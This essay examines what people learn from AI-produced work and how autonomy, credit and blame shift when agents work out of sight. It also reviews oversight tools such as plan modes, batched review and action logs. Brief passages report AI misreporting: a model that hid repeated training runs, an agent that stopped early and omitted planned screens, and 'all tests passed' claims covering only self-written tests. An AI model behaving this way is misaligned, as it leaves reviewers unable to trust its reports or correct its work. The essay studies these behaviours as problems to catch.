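Lean's proof check can also help people learn when they apply it to their own ideas. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor describes using AI to put his papers into Lean as a way to improve his research. Few other fields have a check as quick or as strict. A student who tries to simplify an AI's argument could find out the same day whether the shorter version still holds, whereas a colleague might take months to find a gap in a proof.

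### Developers who cannot explain their programs

Programmers are somewhere between the mathematicians and the bakery owner. Like a proof, a program contains everything that makes it work, and anyone with the files can read it, run it and change it. But tests cover only some of the situations a program will meet, so they rarely check a program as completely as Lean checks a proof.

Many developers accept code without understanding it. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools. In the survey, 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards, and 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. These figures do not show how often either happened, because a developer who had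 done it once counts the same as one who does it every week.

Developers who read the code carefully reported less automation bias and fewer accepted bugs. Developers understood the code if they had written it or if it followed their team's shared conventions. Seniority did not predict understanding. The finding about conventions is encouraging for people who receive finished work, because a team can ask an agent to follow its conventions. It also fits Moshkovitz's difficulty with a proof that used none of her field's usual constructions.

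However, the survey relies on developers' self-reports, and careful readers may differ from the rest in other ways. Experience may still help, despite the finding about seniority. Latif and colleagues describe earlier research by Feng and others in which senior developers kept control by delegating small pieces they could test, while juniors alternated between relying on the AI too much and resisting it. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, success was associated with experience in the subject of the task.

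Among other things, developers learn how to run the AI. They write files of standing instructions that an agent loads each time, such as how the team names things or which libraries it uses. Latif and colleagues call the need for this second, mostly undocumented expertise a "competence paradox", because companies sell the tools as a substitute for expertise. Developers get plenty of practice writing these files but little feedback on them, since they seldom check whether the files help. A study of 238 such files, cited by Latif and colleagues, found at least one departure from good practice in more than 99% of them, with an average of 10.5 per file.

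Developers at Microsoft gave a more hopeful account. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked them what AI let them do at work that they could not do before. Of the 331 answers analysed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, about 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been out of reach or impractical, and 12% described new work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. Some developers said they had learned new skills with the AI's help.

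Choudhuri and colleagues think AI can supply skill faster than it can judge its own work, so developers have to provide the missing judgement. If their judgement grows along with the AI's abilities, they can take on more work and still know whether it is good. Otherwise they become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge and stop finding meaning in it.

The survey cannot show how many developers are on either path. Its questions covered only new abilities, which encouraged positive answers, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied. Developers can also be wrong about their own gains. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. A working app in an unfamiliar language would look the same whether its developer had learned the language or only how to ask AI for the code.

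### When results are enough

| People | How they find out if they are wrong | Can they try their own ideas on the AI or its work? | What they knew already | Sign of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go professionals | A program's estimates and the result of each game | Yes, in any position | Years of full-time play | Better decisions in games without AI |
| Chess grandmasters | AlphaZero's solutions | No, but researchers chose the examples | World-class skill | More new puzzles solved, with no comparison group |
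| Specialists reading AI proofs | The Lean check, where there is one | Yes, by asking an AI or changing the proof | Research experience with similar problems | Simplified proofs and explanations for others |
| Software developers | Tests, and bugs that may appear much later | Yes, by running and changing the code | Varied | Mostly their own reports |

The grandmasters show that people can sometimes learn without asking the AI questions, if someone who understands the system has picked good examples. Everyone else who clearly learned could propose their own ideas and find out what was wrong with them. They also needed time. Lowengrub spent six days on two papers that settled a single question, and Go players have had years.

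None of the people who clearly learned was a beginner. Choi and colleagues found that weaker professional Go players gained more than stronger ones, but even weak professionals have played since childhood. The cases therefore support Mollick's hope for people who already have a skill, but provide almost no evidence on his question about everyone else. The chatbot experiments with students suggest that beginners can learn from an AI that responds to their attempts, but those students rarely worked from finished results.

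Researchers could test what people learn from finished results alone fairly easily, by giving three groups of beginners the same finished work for several weeks. One group would only read it, the second could also ask the AI what would change if some part were different, and the third would have to predict each result before seeing it. They would then test everyone on faulty work, without the AI, to see who had learned to judge it.

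The bakery owner could try the last method on her own past jobs. If she has records of 12 catering jobs and their real costs, she could write down her own price for each, get the agent's quote, compare both with the real cost, and change one item at a time to see what explains the difference. She would get 12 corrections in a day instead of waiting a year or two for new jobs, and she would learn something about the agent's mistakes as well as her own. At 40 minutes a job, though, this would take eight hours, and she gave the quotes to an agent because she did not have that much time.

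## Autonomy, credit and responsibility when the process is hidden

Suppose the bakery owner, who has never written any code, asks an agent for a program that takes cake orders on her website, collects deposits and stops accepting orders for a day once it is full. Two hours later she has a program that works. Customers can order at midnight, and she no longer spends her evenings on the phone.

The program also does two things she doesn't know about. When a Saturday is nearly full, it keeps the last places for large orders and puts small ones on a waiting list. That earns more money, but it turns away regulars she would have squeezed in. When a customer changes an order, the program prints a new kitchen ticket that leaves out any allergy notes.

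People often treat three questions about someone in her position as one: whether she can achieve more than before, whether the choices are still hers, and whether she deserves the credit or blame. The answers can differ, depending on how she gets the program.

| How she gets the program | Can she achieve more? | Are the choices hers? | Does she deserve credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes it in three sentences and accepts the result | Yes, a lot | Only those in her request | A little, for the idea |
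| Writes four pages about how she treats customers, tries the program out and has the agent change it | Yes, a lot | Most of those she cares about | For the design, but not for the code |
| Spends a year learning to program and builds a clumsier version | Somewhat, a year later | Nearly all | For all of it |

The table leaves out blame because blame doesn't depend on who gets credit. If a customer had an allergic reaction, the owner could be at fault in any of the three cases.

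### Why reasons matter for autonomy

In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) distinguish local autonomy, which concerns a narrow part of one's life, from global autonomy, which concerns its larger shape. The owner in the first row gives up some local autonomy over how her shop treats customers, but her global autonomy may grow if she spends her free evenings on something she cares about more. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, also sees AI as both an opportunity and a risk for autonomy.

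*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) focuses more on autonomy within a particular area of work or skill. The owner has this kind of autonomy in baking but never had it in programming, so a professional programmer who accepted the same code unread would have more of it to lose.

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that a hidden process can undermine autonomy even when it produces excellent results. On this account, a system is opaque to a person to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its results, where a cause is anything whose change alone would change the result or its probability. Someone facing an opaque system therefore doesn't know what they could do to get a different result. People shape their lives partly by finding out what affects important decisions and preparing for them, and opacity stops them from doing this.

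Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects people for government jobs. No committee or rival system chooses better candidates, and anyone it rejects can have a person reconsider the application. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad, or whether either is worth giving up time with friends. Vaassen adds that such a student is less responsible for the outcome, because they had no reliable way to bring it about.

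Vaassen's argument applies equally to AI systems and human committees, and it doesn't require a full account of what happens inside either. This answers some philosophers' objection that committees are opaque too, since nobody examines their members' brains. The student only needs to know which changes would reliably change the outcome. By this standard, the bakery owner could make her program fairly transparent without reading its code. She could enter an order for six people and one for sixty on a nearly full Saturday and see which it accepts. But she would first have to suspect that size mattered, and she couldn't learn that from the program's ordinary behaviour.

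People also need information to make sense of what has happened to them. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, from the same book, describes two real cases. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because an automated background check had confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who faced drug charges. Once Taylor knew this, she could try to get the record corrected, although some companies refused. Carmen Arroyo wanted her severely injured son to move into her apartment, but the screening company told the building's manager only that it had found a disqualifying record. Her son had never been convicted of a crime, but she had nothing specific to dispute.

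Rubel and colleagues conclude that Taylor had a claim to information because it would support her practical agency, meaning her ability to act. Arroyo also had a claim based on cognitive agency, the ability to decide for oneself what to believe about one's situation, even if it was too late to change the decision. Other interests can outweigh both claims, but the claims are stronger when the stakes are high and when a system supposedly judges people by things they are responsible for, such as a criminal record.

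These arguments concern people subject to someone else's system, which describes the bakery's customers better than its owner. She chose the agent and can change the program or switch it off, so her claim to an explanation is weaker. But she may owe her customers explanations she cannot give, such as why a regular's order is on a waiting list. *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues that missing explanations can sometimes be justified. The convenience of a website may justify an unexplained waiting list for cakes, but it would hardly justify refusing an injured man a home without explanation.

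### The architect's client

Someone who hires an architect also describes what she wants, waits, and receives something she could not have made. She doesn't understand the structural calculations, and the architect makes thousands of choices without her. Few people would say she has lost her autonomy. If the bakery owner has lost some of hers, the two cases must differ in something besides the hidden work.

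| | An architect's client | The owner with her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to reasons | The architect can explain a choice and usually had the reasons when making it | The agent can explain any choice at once, but the explanation may not match what it did |
| Objecting midway | At several stages, before anyone starts building | If the agent stops to ask, or she tells it to |
| Professional liability | A licensed person answers for the design, usually with insurance | The provider's terms usually tell users to check the output themselves |
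| Shared norms | Building codes, professional training and inspections | Conventions the model learned from people's work, with no inspector |

In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney think the deepest difference is in access to reasons. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, which is knowing what one is doing and why without observing oneself. A man who draws a robot by hand can say why he shaded its arm as he did. If an AI tool shaded the arm, he can only say that it came out that way.

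People who work together often lack practical knowledge of the whole job, too. A sailor may not know why he is hauling a rope, but the captain does, and he can refer the question to her. He still acts intentionally because he relies on her knowledge of a purpose they share. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can rely on an AI system in this way, because it isn't conscious and cannot share a purpose with anyone.

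This relies heavily on consciousness. If the architect's office lets software choose the thickness of a beam, no conscious being has a reason for that exact thickness. But the client probably loses nothing she cares about, because the architect has adopted the result and will answer for it. The client seems to rely on having a person who takes responsibility for the whole design and can revise it, which the bakery owner lacks unless she hires one.

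*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. By that definition, the owner has only partly delegated the job, because she gave the agent authority to decide who goes on the waiting list but still answers to the customers herself.

But liability mostly protects the client from a bad building and does less for her autonomy. If the roof leaks, she can recover the cost of repairs. If the house is sound but she would never have wanted the kitchen at the back, she has a much weaker legal claim. Reviewing the drawings lets her object to the kitchen before it is built. This is also the easiest advantage to give the bakery owner, since an agent can show her a plan before it writes any code.

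Shared norms let people leave a great deal unsaid, so a client doesn't have to ask an architect for a window in the bedroom. The agent also follows many conventions, and probably sent customers a confirmation email without being told to. But it couldn't have learned from any convention that this bakery looks after its regulars. An architect who had never visited the shop wouldn't have known either, but a good one would have asked.

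The comparison suggests that people can keep their autonomy while someone else does work they cannot follow, provided they make the choices they care about and can hold someone to account for the rest. Hiring a human expert does not guarantee this autonomy, because a client who is too intimidated to disagree with a famous architect may end up with a fine house that reflects little of what she values.

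### Borgmann's device paradigm

Even a client who is consulted about everything might lose something by having the work done for her. Albert Borgmann made this argument about modern technology in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). A wood stove gave a family warmth, a place to gather, and jobs such as cutting wood and keeping the fire going. Central heating supplies only the warmth. It requires no skill or attention, and its machinery is out of sight.

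Borgmann called this pattern the device paradigm, in which a device makes a good easily available while hiding the process that produces it. He contrasted devices with focal things, such as a hearth, a musical instrument or a family meal, which take practice and bring people together.

The cake program fits this pattern closely. The owner used to write orders in a book at the counter, where she heard whose birthday it was and what had gone wrong with last year's cake. Now she gets the orders without the conversation. A complete explanation of the code would not bring those conversations back, so Borgmann's concern would remain even if every agent were perfectly transparent.

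*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people want AI agents to do in everyday life and at work. It provides some evidence that their preferences reflect how much they value taking part in an activity, as well as trust and financial benefit. Someone who enjoys a task might therefore refuse to hand it over, even if an agent would do it better. People also distinguished how much work an AI should do from who should make the important decisions.

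Borgmann's critics think he drew too sharp a line. Diane Michelfelder pointed out that the telephone is a device in his sense, yet many women used it to maintain friendships and family ties. Andrew Feenberg made a similar point about computers, describing an online group where people with the fatal nerve disease ALS and their caregivers supported one another. Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that technologies can also create new kinds of involvement with the world. A stove also required hours of chores, and the people who did most of them may have been glad to stop using it.

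The critics seem right that much depends on what people do with a device. The owner could spend her free evenings running a baking class for her regulars. She can also question the agent and have it rebuild the program, which nobody can do with a boiler. Borgmann's point still applies by default, because the program doesn't require her to talk to anyone. But his argument is about what makes a life good, which is a separate question from autonomy. Her choice is autonomous if she weighs the conversations against the free evenings and prefers the evenings.

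### New abilities and extended minds

Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a driverless taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action on the way. Passengers who give only a destination have less control over the journey. But someone who cannot drive gains the ability to travel alone, and it would be odd to say they have lost agency because they did not choose the route.

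Many programmers report similar gains. In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, about 24% of the answers described work that needed skills, knowledge or capacity the developers lacked. One developer who had always worked on the back end could now build user interfaces too. Another had relied entirely on colleagues for data analysis and no longer did, and a third could find things out without bothering a boss.

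About another 13% described work that developers could have done but had never found worth the effort. One developer used AI to automate some tedious updates in an hour, which saved 80 hours of manual work. Writing the same automation without AI would have taken about 30 hours, so the updates would never have been done. This is a gain in agency even on a demanding definition, because the developer already had the goal, knew what a good result looked like, and had been held back only by the effort required.

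Choudhuri and colleagues say that developers at first gain reach, "which is not yet understanding". One developer worried about missing more of the AI's mistakes as their own knowledge went out of date. Developers who no longer depend on colleagues may come to depend on the AI instead, and a colleague can at least explain why a request was a bad idea. The bakery owner started with no programming skill, so she has gained more reach than any of these developers, but she has much less basis for judging what she got.

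The philosopher Andy Clark would question the assumption that people's abilities are only their own if they are inside their heads. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this view to chatbots and similar tools. He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and other things, and mentions that Go players' moves became more original after superhuman programs appeared.

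If Clark is right, the owner's new program could be an extension of her abilities, like a notebook, and it works well enough as a record of her orders. But Clark and Chalmers thought Otto's notebook qualified partly because he always had it with him, trusted it automatically and had accepted the information when he wrote it down. The owner has never heard of the rule about small orders, so she never accepted it. If the program is part of her mind, then her mind contains a policy she would reject.

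Automatic trust is also risky when somebody else fills in the notebook. Such trust is hard to distinguish from the uncritical acceptance that Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Clark recognises the danger and thinks people will have to learn which tools to trust and when.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) accepts that this kind of alarm has often proved unfounded, but gives three reasons why AI might be different. First, AI can replace judgement, whereas writing replaced memory and calculators replaced arithmetic. Second, companies have a commercial interest in getting people to rely on their products. Third, many AI systems learn about their users while the users get less practice.

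The argument about judgement is the most convincing. The commercial argument applies better to chatbots whose makers profit from users' attention than to an agent that people pay to finish a job. Learning about the user could even help the agent respect her autonomy, because an agent that remembered how the owner treats her regulars would have been less likely to put them on a waiting list.

### Signs of lost autonomy in conversations

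Most of these arguments rely on imagined cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find real ones, and analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or the actions they take, or that others take on their behalf, don't fit their values.

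This definition treats skill and autonomy separately. A sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. Someone very effective can still count as disempowered if what they do reflects values that aren't theirs.

A conversation rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured each conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. An AI model rated the conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the four researchers, published approximate rates for each level.

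| What might be distorted | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The person systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The person hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

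Severe cases were rare. Handing over actions to the AI was the rarest kind of severe case, but the most common kind at the mild and moderate levels. The moderate level includes people who regularly ask what they should do about important matters. Typically, the AI wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the person seemed to send it unchanged. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

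Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some people immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the AI.

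People who chose to rate their conversations gave favourable ratings more often than usual when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. Anthropic reports that ratings fell below the usual level once people appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or against their own values. But people who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trained its models on immediate ratings could therefore encourage some of the behaviour that people later regret.

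Sharma and colleagues also mention a more generous explanation, that people may simply want to defer to others on some matters. Margondai and colleagues theorize that people who depend on AI for long enough will come to prefer it, a state they call preference inversion, but they have not measured this. Favourable ratings alone can't show whether someone is content with a sensible arrangement or has lost the habit of deciding.

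The study measures the potential for harm in chats, so it provides little evidence about the effects of work that agents do out of sight. It covers consumer conversations with one company's models, and an automatic filter removed purely technical exchanges, such as help with code, before the detailed rating. The low rate for software development therefore partly reflects an assumption that such conversations are harmless. The ratings were also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a person's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

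Such a study would miss the bakery owner's case. Her program turns away people she would have wanted to serve, so it acts on her behalf in ways that don't fit her values. By the researchers' definition, she is disempowered. But her request was about code, her conversation with the agent contained no moral questions, and she has expressed no regret because she doesn't know what is happening. Finding cases like hers would require asking people what they value and checking whether what their agents built for them fits those values.

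### Credit for commissioned work

The owner might feel awkward if a friend congratulated her on the program. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm explain why in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). How much someone has achieved depends partly on the value of the result, how much they contributed to it and how much effort it took. When a machine takes over the difficult part, the result can be just as valuable even though the person has achieved less. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap and think it matters because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

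In the first row of the opening table, the owner's program is valuable, but writing three sentences took her very little effort, and the agent solved all the hard problems. She can still take credit for seeing that her shop needed it. In the second row she has achieved more, because she had to work out how she treats customers and put it into words. Similarly, an architect's client can be proud of a good brief without claiming to have designed the house.

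People with enough expertise can keep contributing by taking on harder projects. A developer who used to spend a month on one feature might now spend it on a whole product, with as much effort and skill as before. Several of the Microsoft developers described doing something like this. This helps someone like the owner less, because her contribution could remain small however ambitious her requests become.

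The missing credit is also hard to assign to anyone else. The agent learned from programs that many people wrote, and it may have reused an idea from one of them without mentioning it, as the models in Epoch's research test did. The owner can't thank those people because she doesn't know who they are. But she can describe her own part accurately, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did for their minimum-spanning-tree method, so that readers could credit them for their own considerable work on it.

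### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Suppose a customer with a nut allergy orders a cake and later changes the pick-up time. The new ticket has no allergy note, the kitchen uses ground almonds, and he ends up in hospital. The owner deserved little credit for the program, but she may well deserve some blame, because people can be at fault for failing to take care even if they had no part in making the thing that failed.

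How much blame she deserves depends partly on whether she could have found the fault. Say one order in 50 has an allergy note and customers change one in 25. If the two are unrelated, one order in 1,250 has both. If she tested the program on 100 typical orders, there would be about a 92% chance that none revealed the problem. At 50 orders a week, though, the problem would occur about twice a year. A careful person could test a fair amount and still miss it, but someone who thought to test a change to an order with an allergy note would find it on the first try.

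Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a system's makers could not have predicted what it would do and its user could not control it, so nobody seems to deserve the blame. Danaher and Nyholm regard the achievement gap as its mirror image. People often find someone to blame anyway, and Madeleine Clare Elish describes how in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

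One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the light was misleading. An agent's message that all tests have passed can mislead in a similar way, because it covers only the tests the agent came up with.

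At the bakery, the person most at risk of unfair blame is probably the assistant who made the cake. He followed the ticket and had no say in how the shop produced it. The owner's share of the blame is less clear. She chose to trust a new program with allergy notes, where an error could put someone in hospital, and she could have kept them on paper for the first few months. Most people would blame her more if the agent had warned her that it hadn't tested changed orders, and would probably blame her less, and the provider more, if it had assured her that it had. Elish's idea is useful here because it focuses on who could have prevented the accident, but it doesn't imply that the nearest person is always innocent.

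Margondai and colleagues propose a rule for people who take back control from an AI system. Full responsibility should return to them only once they have shown they can do the job again. Until then, they should share it with the system's developers and the organisations that deployed it. This would be fair to a pilot who must take over without warning. It is harder to apply to the owner, who never had the skill in the first place. If people were responsible only for what they could competently do themselves, she could avoid responsibility for her program by never learning anything about it.

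Many developers accept responsibility for AI-written code without a rule requiring it. One developer surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues identified as the gatekeeper and took responsibility for such code before it entered the team's codebase. Earlier research by some of the same researchers found that developers were least willing to let AI act for them where they felt accountable for the outcome. This suggests a practical reason to keep responsibility with people who have real control, since people who expect to answer for something tend to stay involved in it, but giving responsibility to people without control doesn't have this benefit.

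### Can good judgement replace technical skill?

If the owner is to be responsible for a program she cannot read, she needs a way to use it well without reading it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that good character and practised judgement can provide much of what she needs. Their examples are military, but they intend the argument to apply more widely. An experienced officer may see that something is wrong without being able to state a rule for it. Wood and Rebera think people can use the same sense with AI systems, and can get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, by learning the signs that it is near the limit of what it can do.

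Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as something people can run out of. A commander who can handle one threat may decide badly when she faces four at once after a night without sleep. They think she should hand over part of the work to an opaque system if doing it all herself would exhaust the judgement she needs for later decisions, and if she has neither a more predictable system nor a capable colleague to turn to. She might, for example, let the system intercept incoming missiles but keep every other decision about targets. Their default is not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They think character matters because knowing when one has reached one's limits takes honesty and some courage.

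The proposal suits the owner in some ways. To find the allergy fault, she needed a baker's knowledge of how much an allergy matters and how often customers change their minds, not the ability to read code. Being honest about her limits might also have led her to use an established payment service for deposits and to keep the paper notes for a while.

Wood and Rebera argue less convincingly that human sensitivity to a situation cannot be reduced to rules, since otherwise people could, and probably would, program it into machines. But AI models learn many things nobody has managed to write down as rules, including how to recognise handwriting, and it remains to be seen how much of an experienced person's sense of a situation they can learn. The claim that only people can bear responsibility doesn't depend on this. Wood and Rebera insist that handing over a task may redistribute responsibility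 but never removes it.

They also don't think judgement can completely replace technical knowledge. In their view, people should not use a system without at least a basic understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. The owner might fail that test, because she could be honest, careful and an excellent baker and still not know that changing an order creates a new ticket. Good intuitions about a system also come from seeing it succeed and fail many times. A dog handler works with the same dog for years, but the owner may have commissioned only one program, and the model behind it will probably be replaced within months.

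## Ways to keep people able to inspect, direct and practise

The bakery owner could have found the allergy fault without learning to program. If the agent had explained in plain words what happens when a customer orders, pays or changes an order, she would probably have asked about the allergy notes. Before writing any code, it could also have asked her who should get the last places on a busy Saturday. She doesn't want to become a programmer, but she may want to stay good at pricing, which takes practice rather than better explanations.

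Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, some for companies that build agents and some for organisations that use them. They propose two themselves and draw the rest from earlier research, not all of which tested whether the remedy works. Nearly all the remedies take up somebody's time, so it matters how much each one achieves.

### Records people can use

Reviewing changes in batches can make a long record easier to read. The agent finishes a self-contained piece of work, then shows everything it added, removed or changed. In the cake program, one batch could cover everything that happens when a customer changes an order, including the confirmation email and the kitchen ticket. The owner could then compare the old and new tickets side by side and notice that the allergy line was missing. Larger batches mean fewer reviews, but an early mistake can spread through more of the work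 before anyone sees it.

Reviewers can also compare an agent's summary with a log of its actions kept by ordinary software. In Epoch AI's research test, this comparison would have revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated its training runs without reporting the repeats. Another AI could make the comparison cheaply, though it might miss something too.

Agents can also attach evidence to their claims. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a planning tool for programmers in which each plan includes acceptance criteria, statements that should be true of the finished program. In their test, 16 plans contained 210 criteria. The agents marked 161 as met and attached a record of the evidence to each. The other 49 needed a person's judgement, so a reviewer would know where to look first. But the agents wrote the records and the participants never saw them, so the test does not show whether the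 records help people catch mistakes.

Evidence only helps people who look at it. Felder and colleagues cite research in which sources helped people judge when to rely on an AI, while explanations made them accept its advice more often, whether or not the advice was right. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The owner would probably learn more from a sample than from a citation. If the agent showed her the tickets for one nut-free order before and after a change, she could judge them in seconds from what she already knows.

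### Plans agreed before the work starts

Many agents now have a plan mode. The agent studies the task and writes a plan, the person can ask for changes, and work starts only after the person approves. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user approves by pressing a button or typing "accept". The paper hypothesises that plans expose misunderstandings early and let people watch the agent less closely afterwards.

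*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a test of a plan mode for spreadsheet agents with 24 people. The plan mode changed how participants exchanged information with the AI and improved their opinion of working with it, though this doesn't mean their spreadsheets were better. The findings helped shape the plan mode in Microsoft Excel.

People often don't read plans closely. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect it later. One skipped a section and found during deployment that reading it would have saved 30 minutes. Even a careful reader can miss a problem if the plan leaves out the relevant fact. One plan relied on a connection blocked by a network restriction, which another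 team had documented deep in its wiki.

Waypoint is designed to mark the assumptions and decisions in a plan so that people can comment on each one. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
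|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

With Waypoint, developers addressed more of what the program should do and how to check it, and spent less effort on how the plan was presented. Fifteen of the 16 said it helped them better understand what the agent would do, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz. They were also more willing to let the agent go ahead, which is worrying if the plans only looked better without being better.

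The programs provide little evidence either way. All 32 passed every test of the required features, but so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were also lenient enough to pass a program whose agent had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile screens. The difference in requests carried out is more encouraging, but most of the requests that agents ignored in ordinary plan mode concerned testing and checking, which Waypoint builds into the process. The study had few participants, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

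Plans can also make people too trusting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let users revise an agent's plan and help carry out each step, and concluded that people easily trust a plan that merely looks plausible. Asking them questions about the plan might help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. For three of the tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan and carried it into the draft. Some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the steps, some about what would happen if an important step changed, some both and some neither.

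People who considered the assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes. The difference between them and people who got no questions was not statistically significant. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, suggests that the questions about assumptions made people less accurate. But that analysis also reverses the raw finding that people judged sound work more accurately than faulty work, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. The study therefore leaves it unclear whether these questions are better than none. An AI wrote the assumptions, so the questions would leave out any it overlooked.

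### Pauses and alternatives

A plan cannot include what people learn once the work is under way. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people could edit the messages of a team of agents and see what the team did next. They made 24 edits over eight sessions. Some made the instructions more specific, some simplified the task, and others changed the plan. Each edit showed what the agents would have done with different instructions.

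*Plover* (2026) describes a tool whose agents operate software through its ordinary screens. Six people who tried an early version wanted to be able to pause the agent. One of them trusted the plan but found the stream of low-level steps overwhelming. These studies provide evidence of what people want from a pause, but they did not establish that pausing led to better work.

Frequent pauses can also become routine, as they did in Anthropic's test of permission requests. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues had learned to answer an agent's confirmations with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what an agent may do without asking. The owner could let her agent choose colours and file names, but require it to ask before deciding which customers to turn away or what the kitchen sees. This would work only if the agent recognised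 that a rule about large orders turns some customers away.

Offering alternatives can reveal a choice that people might miss if they saw only one answer. For the second shop, the agent could show the owner three forecasts. She would earn back her $90,000 in 22.5 months if the old shop lost no profit, in about 26 months if it lost $500 a month, and in 30 months if it lost $1,000 a month. It would be even more useful to tell her how much profit the old shop can lose before she misses her target. To earn the money back in 24 months, she needs an extra $3,750 a month. The new shop is expected to make $4,000 a month, so the old shop can lose at most $250 of its monthly profit. She knows her customers, so she can judge how likely it is to lose more.

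Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering alternatives before consequential steps, but comparing them takes time. Several answers from the same agent may also leave out the same thing. For example, three forecasts with different rents would not help if they all ignored the old shop.

### Answering first

People can get some practice while using AI by working out their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other cognitive forcing functions, which are features designed to make people think before they accept an answer. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

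Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Others worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
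| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | 48% | 57% |

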